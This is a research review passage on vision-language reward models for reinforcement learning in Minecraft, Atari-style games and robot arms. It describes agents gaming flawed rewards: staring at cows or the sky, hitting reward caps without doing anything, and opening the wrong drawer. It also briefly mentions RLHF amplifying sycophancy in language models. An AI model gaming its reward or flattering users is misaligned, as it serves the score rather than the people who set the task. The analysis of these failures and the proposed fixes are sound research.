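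Other researchers had much less success with MineCLIP. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to train agents to collect logs, hunt a cow and hunt a sheep. The agents succeeded in 0 to 1% of attempts, while agents that imitated recorded play succeeded in 45 to 48%. Cai and colleagues blamed the reward, which didn't consistently rise as the agent approached the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) also criticized the reward, reporting that it was similarly high whenever the target was in view.

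The reward alone can't explain how well agents perform, because the same model produced an 83.5% success rate in one study and about 1% in another. One difference is that Fan and colleagues saved their agents' best attempts and trained the agents to imitate them, which improved results considerably. Jiang and colleagues left this step out, and their MineCLIP agents hunted cows successfully only 11.6% of the time. Imitating past successes should help most when the reward gives little guidance, because it lets an agent learn more from a kill it made by chance.

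### Rewarding the agent for getting closer

Jiang and colleagues developed a model, CLIP4MC, to provide the missing guidance. They assumed that an agent further along in a task is usually closer to its target, so the target looks larger. To estimate the target's size in a frame, they compared each small patch of the frame with the names of things in the game and drew a box around the largest region that matched the target.

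They first tried giving less weight to training videos in which the target looked small. This failed because the model still learned to separate all the matching videos from the mismatched ones. They then swapped labels instead. During contrastive training, they sometimes exchanged a matching video for a random mismatched one, so that the model learned to treat the true match as a mismatch. If the box covers a fraction A of the image, the probability of a swap is

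$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{A}{0.02},\, 0\right)$$

A video loses its correct label almost half the time when the cow is barely visible, a quarter of the time when the cow covers 1% of the image, and never when it covers 2% or more. In MineCLIP's frames, 2% is a square about 29 pixels wide. The model therefore learns to give lower scores when the cow is small and far away.

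Jiang and colleagues also cleaned the training data, since many YouTube clips didn't match what the player was saying. To separate the effect of cleaning from that of swapping labels, they retrained MineCLIP on the cleaned data without swapping labels. All agents received a bonus of 100 for success.

| Success rate (%) | Original MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
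| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |

CLIP4MC did better on all four hunts. For cows, most of the improvement came from swapping labels, but for chickens more than half came from the cleaner data. Each figure is an average of only four training runs. The original MineCLIP's 11.6% for cows has a standard error of 11.1 points, which is consistent with one run reaching about 45% and the other three learning almost nothing.

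The models hardly differed on milking and shearing. Once the agent is next to a cow with a bucket, it only has to use the bucket, which it will soon do by chance. Spiders and zombies approach the agent. A hunted animal runs away after the first hit, so the agent has to chase it and attack again. A reward that reflects only the object's presence is therefore enough for the easy tasks, but not for hunting, which requires a longer sequence of actions.

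Loitering probably doesn't explain the failed hunts, because the bonus was too small. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the reward model's score by 0.1, so it was worth less than 0.1 per step. At their discount factor of 0.99, looking at a cow forever was worth less than 10, compared with 100 for an immediate kill. Even with no other reward on the way, a kill was worth more than looking forever if it took fewer than about 229 steps. A lack of guidance explains the failures better, and it also explains why a reward that rises as the agent approaches would help.

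The agent trained to hunt chickens with the original MineCLIP tended to keep looking at the sky, which suggests that the sky received a high score. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to the mismatched training clips, and the agent trained with the cleaned data did much better. As with object bias, the agent looked at something that earned reward instead of doing the task, although here the high score didn't depend on a chicken being in view.

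Jiang and colleagues also measured how closely the rewards followed the target's apparent size over 5,000 steps of cow hunting, using a logarithmic scale to emphasise small sizes. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for MineCLIP with cleaned data and 0.62 for the original MineCLIP. The 0.62 is compatible with the claim that MineCLIP gives much the same reward whenever the cow is visible, because a reward that depends only on whether a cow is visible would also correlate with size if some of the frames contained no cow.

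The correlation shows that CLIP4MC improves guidance towards the object, but the method doesn't add action recognition. The swapping rule uses the size of the target and not the verb, so a cow that fills the frame keeps its label whether the player is attacking it, milking it or standing beside it. If the bonus is small enough, an agent could still loiter, though closer to the cow. The method also depends on having an object to approach. For "dig a hole", there is no hole to measure until the agent has finished, and Jiang and colleagues expected no benefit from swapping labels for that task.

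### Flat rewards on robot arms

*RMTL* (2026) describes the same two problems in a robot arm trained with an encoder-based reward. With a single description of the desired outcome, the reward was nearly flat for most of an attempt, because the gripper spent many steps far from anything the description mentioned. Separate descriptions for approaching, aligning and grasping gave a reward that rose within each stage. Even then, the agent had to begin training close to the goal, because the reward was too uninformative from random starting positions.

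Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *MARVL* that irrelevant actions in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, often earned small but steady positive scores, which agents could accumulate instead of making progress.

Some of the faults they found have little to do with objects. The image embeddings from five Meta-World tasks clustered by camera angle rather than by task. The reward also fluctuated and sometimes fell while the arm was correctly pressing a button. A model that scored only the button's presence would have given a steady reward, so object bias is not necessarily the cause of a poor reward.

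### When a VLM reward is worse than none

Huang and colleagues trained agents in the three games from their earlier tests with altered videos and instructions. Each agent worked through a list of instructions and received an encoder-based reward for the current one. They compared these agents with agents trained using DEIR, which rewards an agent for seeing new things and doesn't use language. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and also received the game's own rare rewards. The score combines the success rates for all the instructions and can be compared only within a game.

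| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

On average, agents with a VLM reward scored 49% and 41% lower than agents given only the exploration reward, DEIR. Some of this difference is due to DEIR being good at exploration. But agents with VLM rewards also scored lower than agents with no added reward in all three games, though only slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Adding Pixl2R, a VLM reward, to DEIR lowered the Minigrid score from 55.5 to 17.3, which is hard to explain unless the VLM reward was misleading the agent.

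In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to pick up a key and leave the room, but maps of where it received rewards show that it was rewarded across large parts of the room and even for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues also saw agents repeat the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of learning the harder ones that depend on timing.

The reward system limited loitering by capping the reward for each instruction at 2.0 and then moving on to the next, but this created another problem. An agent that scored 0.4 per step for having the right object in view would reach the cap in five steps, and the system would treat the instruction as complete although the agent had done nothing.

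It is not clear how much of the damage came from object bias, because each game has another possible explanation:

- In Minigrid, the reward models often failed to reward an agent that had reached its goal, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar graphics, which consist of simple shapes. This game also has by far the largest drop in score.
- In Crafter, the researchers added a fixed list of instructions that led to mining a diamond. The list didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack, and they found that it hindered the agent. Even a perfect reward for following the list might have lowered the score.
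- In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the differences are small, and it is unknown what the reward model was responding to when the character fell off a cliff. It could have been a nearby object, the downward movement or something else.

### Missed rewards and mistaken rewards

To remove the effects of graphics and training data, Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM with simulated reward models that used the character's true position. These agents had to get through three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The exploration reward this time was RND, which also rewards new observations. The last column measures learning speed.

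| Added reward | Success rate | Share of training episodes won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| Perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.287 |
| RND | 100% | 0.550 |
| RND and perfect instruction reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| RND and rewards for near misses | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| RND and rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Of the two faulty rewards, the one for near misses is closer to object bias. It gave the agent a small reward for coming within a certain distance of the right place, even if the agent never got there. This lowered the success rate from 100% to 73.3%, although results varied greatly over the five runs. The other faulty reward also counted later instructions before the agent had completed earlier ones, so agents tried to walk to the exit door without first getting the key. This was the most harmful fault in the experiment, but it concerns the order of steps, not objects.

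Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They treat RND alone as a case in which the agent misses every instruction reward, and this agent still always succeeded. But the top two rows of the table suggest that false negatives are harmless only if the agent has some other way to find the goal. Without an exploration reward, agents had 100% success with a perfect instruction reward and 0% when they missed all of it.

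Another experiment compared missing and mistaken rewards more directly. One simulated model left out a percentage of the correct rewards, and the other gave a single reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The mistaken rewards lowered the final score more, even though each was a tenth the size of a correct one.

However, equal percentages don't mean equal amounts of error, because a game has many more irrelevant states than subgoals. With 10 subgoals worth one point each and 1,000 irrelevant states, an error rate of 10% would remove one point of correct reward but make ten points of mistaken reward available. The experiment shows that many small mistaken rewards can together be harmful, but not that a mistaken reward is worse than a missed one of the same size.

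### Why overestimates may do more harm

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which assumes that the only real reward is 1 for reaching the goal. If the shortest route to the goal takes T steps, the best possible value of the current state is γ^T, where γ is the discount factor. They treat the VLM reward as an estimate of this value, written h(s). When the reward model wrongly counts an instruction as completed, h(s) is too high, because the agent will have to go back and do the step properly. For example, if γ is 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth 0.37, but h(s) is 0.82 if the reward model's score implies that only 20 steps remain.

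They then use a result from a framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. It splits the difference between the best policy and the agent's policy into two parts. One part comes from imperfect learning, and the other, called bias, comes from learning with the estimate instead of the true reward alone. The bias is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t) - \tilde{V}^*(s_t)\big)\right]\right)$$

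Here V\* is the true value of a state under the best policy, π\*, and Ṽ\* is the best value under the modified reward. The weight β is between 0 and 1, and the agent relies less on the estimate as β increases.

The first sum grows when the estimates are too low, and the second when they are too high. The first covers the states visited by the best policy, which doesn't change as the agent learns. The second covers the states visited by the agent's own policy, which training draws towards states with high estimates. In the cow example, the reward model overestimates the value of looking at the cow, so the agent learns to look at it for longer, and the overestimates add up. Underestimated states don't attract the agent in this way.

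Huang and colleagues conclude that false negatives leave the bias bounded, while false positives can increase it without limit. But if scores can't exceed 1, the bias from false positives is bounded too. At a discount factor of 0.99, the sum for false positives is then at most 100. The sum for false negatives is at most about 2 if β is 0.5, so false positives can still do much more harm in the worst case. These are only upper bounds, however, and a higher bound doesn't prove that an agent will learn more slowly.

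The half about false negatives also has a gap. The proof requires that estimates are never too high, and that a state's estimate is no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state when the agent takes the best action. False negatives scattered among correct rewards can break the second condition even when no estimate is above the true value. For example, if the model correctly gives one state 0.5 but misses the next one and gives it 0, the first estimate is higher than the condition allows.

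The argument also assumes that a higher score means the agent is closer to the goal, which is doubtful for a model that scores near and distant cows almost the same. And it assumes that every successful route passes through the steps in the instructions. This wasn't true in the researchers' own simulated experiment, where the agent with only an exploration reward found a shorter route by jumping straight to a rope, skipping the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions.

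## Can a reward model recognise the action but miss the object?

Yes, Robometer and RoboReward both give high scores to a robot that opens the wrong drawer, and policies trained on those scores open the wrong drawer more often. The error is easy to overlook because the same policies also get better at opening the right drawer. The best evidence comes from Luo and colleagues.

### Early signs on a real robot

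Liang and colleagues had already seen a reward model make this kind of mistake during training. They told a robot to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy succeeded 20% of the time, and they improved it with about 40 minutes of reinforcement learning. The reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded and should end.

RoboReward reported 51 successes during this training, and 45 of them were false, often because the robot had picked up something other than the bowl. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them real. In 20 test trials afterwards, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded 55% of the time and the one trained with Robometer 85%. So the policy trained with RoboReward improved considerably even though most of the reported successes were false.

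*TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives another example. A robot was told to put an onion in a pot but put an egg there instead. The two sizes of RoboReward scored this 4 and 5 out of 5. The correct score was 1 under the rule that Lee and colleagues used for RoboReward's training data.

The bowl experiment might suggest that Robometer had solved the problem. Liang and colleagues also show a video in which Robometer's progress score stayed low after the robot grasped the wrong object.

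### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on their harder middle-drawer task, where the drawers look alike. They began with a policy trained on demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it opened the middle drawer 17.2% of the time, and 14.1% of attempts were wrong-object failures, in which it opened the upper drawer instead.

They then trained this policy with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run, using a different reward in each group of runs. The Robometer reward was the model's success score for the last of eight frames. As a control, they used the true outcome, which was how far open the middle drawer ended up in the simulator. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

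| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True outcome | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase in the control runs could be due to chance, but the increase with Robometer is too large for that. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs, while the changes in the five control runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. Both groups used the same policy, scene and algorithm, so the reward must have caused the difference.

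The published training method, used in the bowl experiment, penalises the policy at every step, adds Robometer's progress score to the reward, and ends the attempt once the success score exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the success score exceeded this threshold in 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes. It also did so earlier in the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes. Ending early avoids further penalties, so opening the wrong drawer could produce a higher total reward than opening the right one.

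Most of the new wrong-object failures after training came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting policy, which had some earlier training on learned rewards, and compared the same test attempts before and after training on Robometer. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in some other way became successes, 189 became wrong-object failures, and only 45 went from success to wrong-object failure. The policy got better at opening drawers in general, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

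The effect carried over to a physical robot. The researchers ran the trained policies, without further training, on a real arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy on the real robot (%) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the true outcome | 20.0 | 10.0 |

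The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect on the real robot is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

### Changing the drawer in the instruction

A high score for the wrong drawer could mean that the instruction has no effect on Robometer's scores. To test this, Luo and colleagues rescored the same 3,584 drawer videos with different instructions.

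| Mean Robometer score | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The instruction clearly matters, because the scores collapse when it is about a cup. But when it names the top drawer, the videos of the middle drawer opening score higher than before, and the videos of the top drawer opening score slightly lower. The sum D, used earlier for the two stapler tasks, summarises this:

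$$D = (0.679 - 0.747) + (0.602 - 0.619) = -0.085$$

A perfect reward model would score 2, and a model that ignored which drawer the instruction named would score 0. Robometer scores slightly below 0. RoboReward-8B has the same problem. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 when the middle drawer opened and 4.83 when the top one did.

Luo and colleagues conclude that Robometer recognises the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction refers to. The cup instruction is weaker evidence of task recognition than it seems, because it changes both the verb and the object. If the scene contained no cup, a model that only checked for the named object would also give low scores. The other failures, in which the policy opened neither drawer far enough to count, are better evidence. They show the same cabinet, but Robometer gave those from the starting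 policy an average score of only about 0.18, so it can tell that a drawer has opened. Nobody rescored the videos with "close the middle drawer", so we don't know whether it can tell opening from closing.

The error also occurs with objects other than drawers. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects on a table, using 25 kinds of object. They scored each video with the correct instruction and with one that named the other object. With the correct instruction, Robometer almost always gave later frames higher progress scores. With the wrong one, its score still rose during about 76% of the video, although the gripper never went near the named object.

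Robometer responded somewhat to the object in this test. Its average final score with the correct instruction was 0.37 higher than its average peak score with the wrong one. On a scale from 0 to 1, that gap still leaves a lot of reward for moving the wrong object.

### Why overall accuracy hides the error

Robometer distinguishes successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. When successes are compared only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC is 0.539, barely better than guessing.

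Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1 - \lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, so λ is 0.17. The AUROC against other failures is 0.914, which gives

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

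Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In the experiment with the second starting policy, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures higher than successes, with an AUROC of 0.372, but its overall AUROC was 0.813. Both figures cover all the attempts collected before and after training.

Overall accuracy is still useful. More accurate rewards produced more successful policies in Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, and Robometer's high AUROC fits the rise in success here. But the overall figure depends mainly on the most common failures, and training can make a rarer failure common.

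### Which behaviours training makes more common

Robometer gave wrong-object failures slightly lower scores than successes on average, 0.61 compared with 0.64, so it may seem odd that training made them more common. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

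$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here r is the reward for a whole attempt, π₀ is the starting policy, and the KL divergence measures how much the new policy differs from it. A large β means a heavy penalty and therefore weak optimisation. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

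where τ is an attempt. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum is at π = π_β. The best policy makes the same attempts as the starting policy, but it makes high-scoring ones more often. Adding up all the attempts with outcome c gives that outcome's new probability:

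$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c) \, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

When 1/β is small, the exponentials are close to 1 + r/β, and to first order

$$\log p_\beta(c) \approx \log p_0(c) + \frac{\bar{r}_c - \bar{r}}{\beta}$$

where the r with subscript c is the mean reward for outcome c, and the other is the mean over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

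On the drawer task, the overall mean was only 0.32, because most attempts were low-scoring failures. With 1/β = 1, the estimate for wrong-object failures is

$$14.1\% \times e^{0.61 - 0.32} \approx 18.8\%$$

The same calculation takes successes from 17.2% to about 23.7%. Both increase at the expense of the other failures.

The value 1/β = 1 is only an illustration. To make a proper prediction, Luo and colleagues chose β to match the increase in reward that training had achieved, then reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts. This predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points and successes by 9.7. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.2 and 10.0. An exact match would be surprising, because the formula can only change how often the policy does things it already did, whereas training can also create new behaviour.

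Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if it earns a higher average reward than correcting the user. They also showed that the size of the change depends on how often the starting policy already agrees and how often it corrects. Similarly, if a robot never opens the wrong drawer before training, there are no such errors for training to amplify.

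Current robot policies make such mistakes. *InstructMove* (2026) tested a policy called π0.5 on scenes with several similar objects. It reports that most failed attempts ended with the robot lifting the wrong object, such as a yellow lotion bottle when the instruction was to pick up a yellow lemon.

Under strong optimisation, the average score matters less than which attempts score highest. Luo and colleagues optimised this strongly in a smaller experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that the policy used to generate its movements. In two runs with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, so here the problem would have been visible in the success rate.

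### Stacking the wrong cube

Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training. In this task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube, the decoy, nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The rule therefore has to compare the two kinds of stack with each other, not with the average attempt.

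With a decoy that was nearly the same red, Robometer gave these average scores to the starting policy's stacks:

| Cube stacked | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Changing the position shifted the score by 0.15 to 0.18, while changing the cube shifted it by only 0.03 to 0.06. The rule predicts that training will favour the second position, whichever cube is there. When the decoy was in the second position, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, as predicted, while training on the true outcome eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training on Robometer reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero, again as predicted.

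The near-red decoy is a demanding test because its colour was 90% of the way from blue to the target's red. Robometer did not make the same error with a blue decoy, whose stacks scored only 0.12 and 0.17. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. The policy chose a position the same way for both decoy colours, and the low scores for blue stacks outweighed the preference for the second position. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero, as the rule predicted.

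LIV, the encoder-based reward that compares the final frame with the instruction, made the opposite mistake. In the smaller experiment with fixed noise sequences, all four training runs on LIV increased stacking of the blue cube, but none clearly increased stacking of the near-red one. So Robometer's success with the blue cube doesn't mean other reward models can distinguish the two cubes.

### A check before training

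The rule suggests testing a reward model by running the starting policy, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring every attempt with the model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The test took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos.

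The prediction was right in all nine experiments where Luo and colleagues applied it, and in seven they made it before training. The experiments aren't fully independent, because several used the same starting policy. The table shows the drawer experiments, including one with the re-rendered reward, a corrected version of Robometer described below.

| Reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for all attempts | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
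|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | +11.1 |
| Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | +3.8 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | +1.9 |

The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Among the four rewards that failed the check, the one with the largest difference between the two means, 0.36, had the smallest increase. One reason is that the training algorithm rescales rewards, so a small difference can have as much influence as a large one.

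The choice of comparison group also matters. In the stacking arrangement with the decoy in the first position, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Comparing those two averages, as on the drawer task, would have led the researchers to predict more wrong-object stacks, but these disappeared. The check worked because the researchers knew that the policy was choosing between two cubes. With a new robot and a cluttered table, it may be much less obvious which behaviours compete.

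### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model fails the check, training less doesn't solve the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures increased at every stage of training, so stopping early would have reduced both these failures and the successes.

It also doesn't help to subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" to cancel whatever the two drawers have in common. In the earlier table, this difference is 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068 for successes and 0.619 − 0.602 = +0.017 for wrong-object failures. The failures get the higher result because the instruction's effect on the original scores was in the wrong direction.

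Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved by more than a millimetre. This rule would have denied reward to 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because they had nudged another drawer that far. After training with the rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

Their successful correction is the re-rendered reward. After each attempt, the simulator recreates the eight frames that Robometer scores, with every unnamed object in its original position. The robot and the named object appear as they did during the attempt. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show its arm in the same place but the upper drawer still closed, so Robometer can't reward the robot for opening it.

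On the drawer task, training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true outcome. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had risen to 69%, this reward cut them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

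The method needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each object's position and a way to identify the objects named in the instruction. The policies can run on a real robot afterwards, but the method can't correct rewards for attempts recorded only on camera. It would also have trouble with instructions that omit necessary objects. If the robot has to fetch a spoon from a closed drawer and the instruction mentions only the spoon, restoring the drawer's position would erase a step the robot had to take.

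Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of the same action performed on another object in the scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes edited images of this kind, in which a different object replaces the target in front of the gripper.

### Object bias and the opposite error

These results need not conflict with the evidence that vision-language models recognise objects better than actions, because recognising a drawer is different from working out which of three drawers an instruction means and whether that one moved. A model could detect that a drawer is in view and that something has opened, but still fail to connect the two.

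Such a model could make either error, depending on what varies between a policy's attempts. In the drawer scene, the drawers are always in view and attempts differ in whether one opens, so the policy learns to open drawers. In Minecraft, an untrained agent sometimes has a cow in view but almost never kills one, so most of the variation in reward comes from whether a cow is in view, and the agent learns to find cows. This explanation is an inference, and no experiment has tested both errors with the same reward model and policy.

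The check before training could help with such an experiment. The derivation works for any outcome, so one could label wrong-action executions, such as touching the middle drawer's handle without opening it, and compare their average score with that of the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues didn't do this. Their category of other failures averaged about 0.18 on the drawer task, below the overall mean of 0.32, but it combines attempts that never reached the cabinet with any that grasped the right handle and slipped. If the attempts that slipped averaged above 0.32, we would expect training to make them more common, and the category's average would hide this just as the overall AUROC hid the wrong-object failures.

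## Can training with harder examples correct the reward model?

Training with harder examples can partly correct the reward model. Models get much better at recognising verbs and frame order when trained on examples that differ only in the verb or the order of the frames. Similar changes have made robot rewards more accurate and helped policies learn. But the experiments that changed only the verb didn't involve rewards, and those with rewards didn't separately measure how much the score depends on the action and on the object. The claim that harder examples reduce object bias in a reward model is therefore only an inference.

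### Why random mismatches are too easy

Liang and colleagues train Robometer partly on videos paired with another task's instruction, setting the progress target to zero. They also train it to pick which of two videos of different tasks fits an instruction.

A model can detect most randomly mismatched instructions by checking only the object. Suppose a dataset has every combination of 20 verbs and 100 objects, all equally common, with one object in each video. A randomly chosen wrong instruction then names the video's object only about 1% of the time, so a model that gives zero reward whenever the named object is missing would score the other 99% correctly.

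A model trained on random mismatches doesn't need to recognise the verb or work out which object the robot moved, because the object in the wrong instruction usually isn't in the scene. This training can therefore leave both object bias and the opposite error uncorrected. That fits Robometer's results on the drawer videos, where "pick up the cup" earned almost nothing but naming the wrong drawer made little difference to the score.

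An early study shows how much the choice of mismatch can matter. In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) trained detectors for spatial relations, such as an orange being in a bowl, to use as rewards. They used about ten minutes of head-mounted camera video in which a person moved things around and described each step aloud. They took the last frames of each step as positive examples and the first frames as negative ones. Both show the same orange and bowl, so only the arrangement differs.

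| Accuracy | In | Behind | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Random negatives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard negatives | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The detector trained on random negatives probably gave the same answer for every image. Doing so would score 0.50, because half of the test images for each relation were correct.

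The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the random negatives came from a photo collection and the hard ones from the videos. It also doesn't test object bias directly, because the part of the detector that judges the relation receives the wording and the position and size of each object's box, but not what the objects look like. The result does support the more general idea that a detector learns a relation only if some of its negative examples differ in that relation.

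### Replacing the verb in a caption

Momeni and colleagues applied this idea to verbs. They gave each training caption to PaLM, a large language model, and asked for ten sentences with a different meaning in which only the action verbs had changed. For example, PaLM turned "two brown horses eating grass" into "two brown horses running on the grass". With such captions in the batch, recognising the horses is no longer enough to find the right caption.

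Simply adding them caused a new problem, because some verbs then appeared almost only in wrong captions. Let S be the number of times a verb phrase appears in the original captions and G the number of times it appears in PaLM's. With B videos in a batch, the ratio of its appearances as a wrong answer to its appearances as a right answer is

$$R = (B - 1) + B\,\frac{G}{S}$$

Each batch contained 256 videos. Suppose "opens" appears 1,000 times in the original captions and "sculpts" only 10 times, and each appears 500 times in the captions PaLM generated. The ratio of negative to positive video-caption pairs is then 383 for "opens" and 13,055 for "sculpts". A model could reduce its loss by giving every caption with "sculpts" a low score, whatever the video showed. If the model were later used as a reward model, an agent told to sculpt something would receive little reward even when it succeeded.

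Momeni and colleagues corrected this in two steps. They compared each video with its own altered captions but not with those of other videos in the batch, which reduces the last term to G/S and changes the ratios in the example to 255.5 and 305. They also discarded some of PaLM's captions so that G was close to S for every phrase, which brings both ratios to about 256. A separate loss matched each video with a short phrase, such as "eating grass", to give the verb more weight than it has in a long caption.

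The resulting model did better on several tests that depend on verbs, including SVO-Probes and a set of Kinetics classes that are hard to tell apart without the verb, such as brushing hair and curling hair. It did about as well as before on tests that depend on nouns. These tests measure recognition, so they don't show whether an agent would learn more from the model's scores.

The altered captions also contain errors. For a video of a person drawing a dragon, one of PaLM's supposedly wrong captions is "a person doodles a dragon", which may well be true. In another caption, PaLM changed the verb but also replaced "dark" with "daylight", so a model could reject the caption from the lighting alone.

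### Rewriting the instruction for a robot video

Lee and colleagues also changed the text, but they aimed each new instruction at a particular score rather than replacing the verb. GPT-5 mini first describes a successful video and plans four ways the video could fail to fulfill a different instruction or fulfill it only partly. A smaller language model then writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4. Finally, GPT-5 mini rejects any inconsistent results.

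The prompts don't specify how many instructions should change the verb or the object. In their example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove, and neither alternative instruction changes only the verb. "Place pepper in the shelf" would earn partial credit and changes only the destination. "Clean the pot on the stove" would earn a 1 and changes both the verb and the object the robot has to handle.

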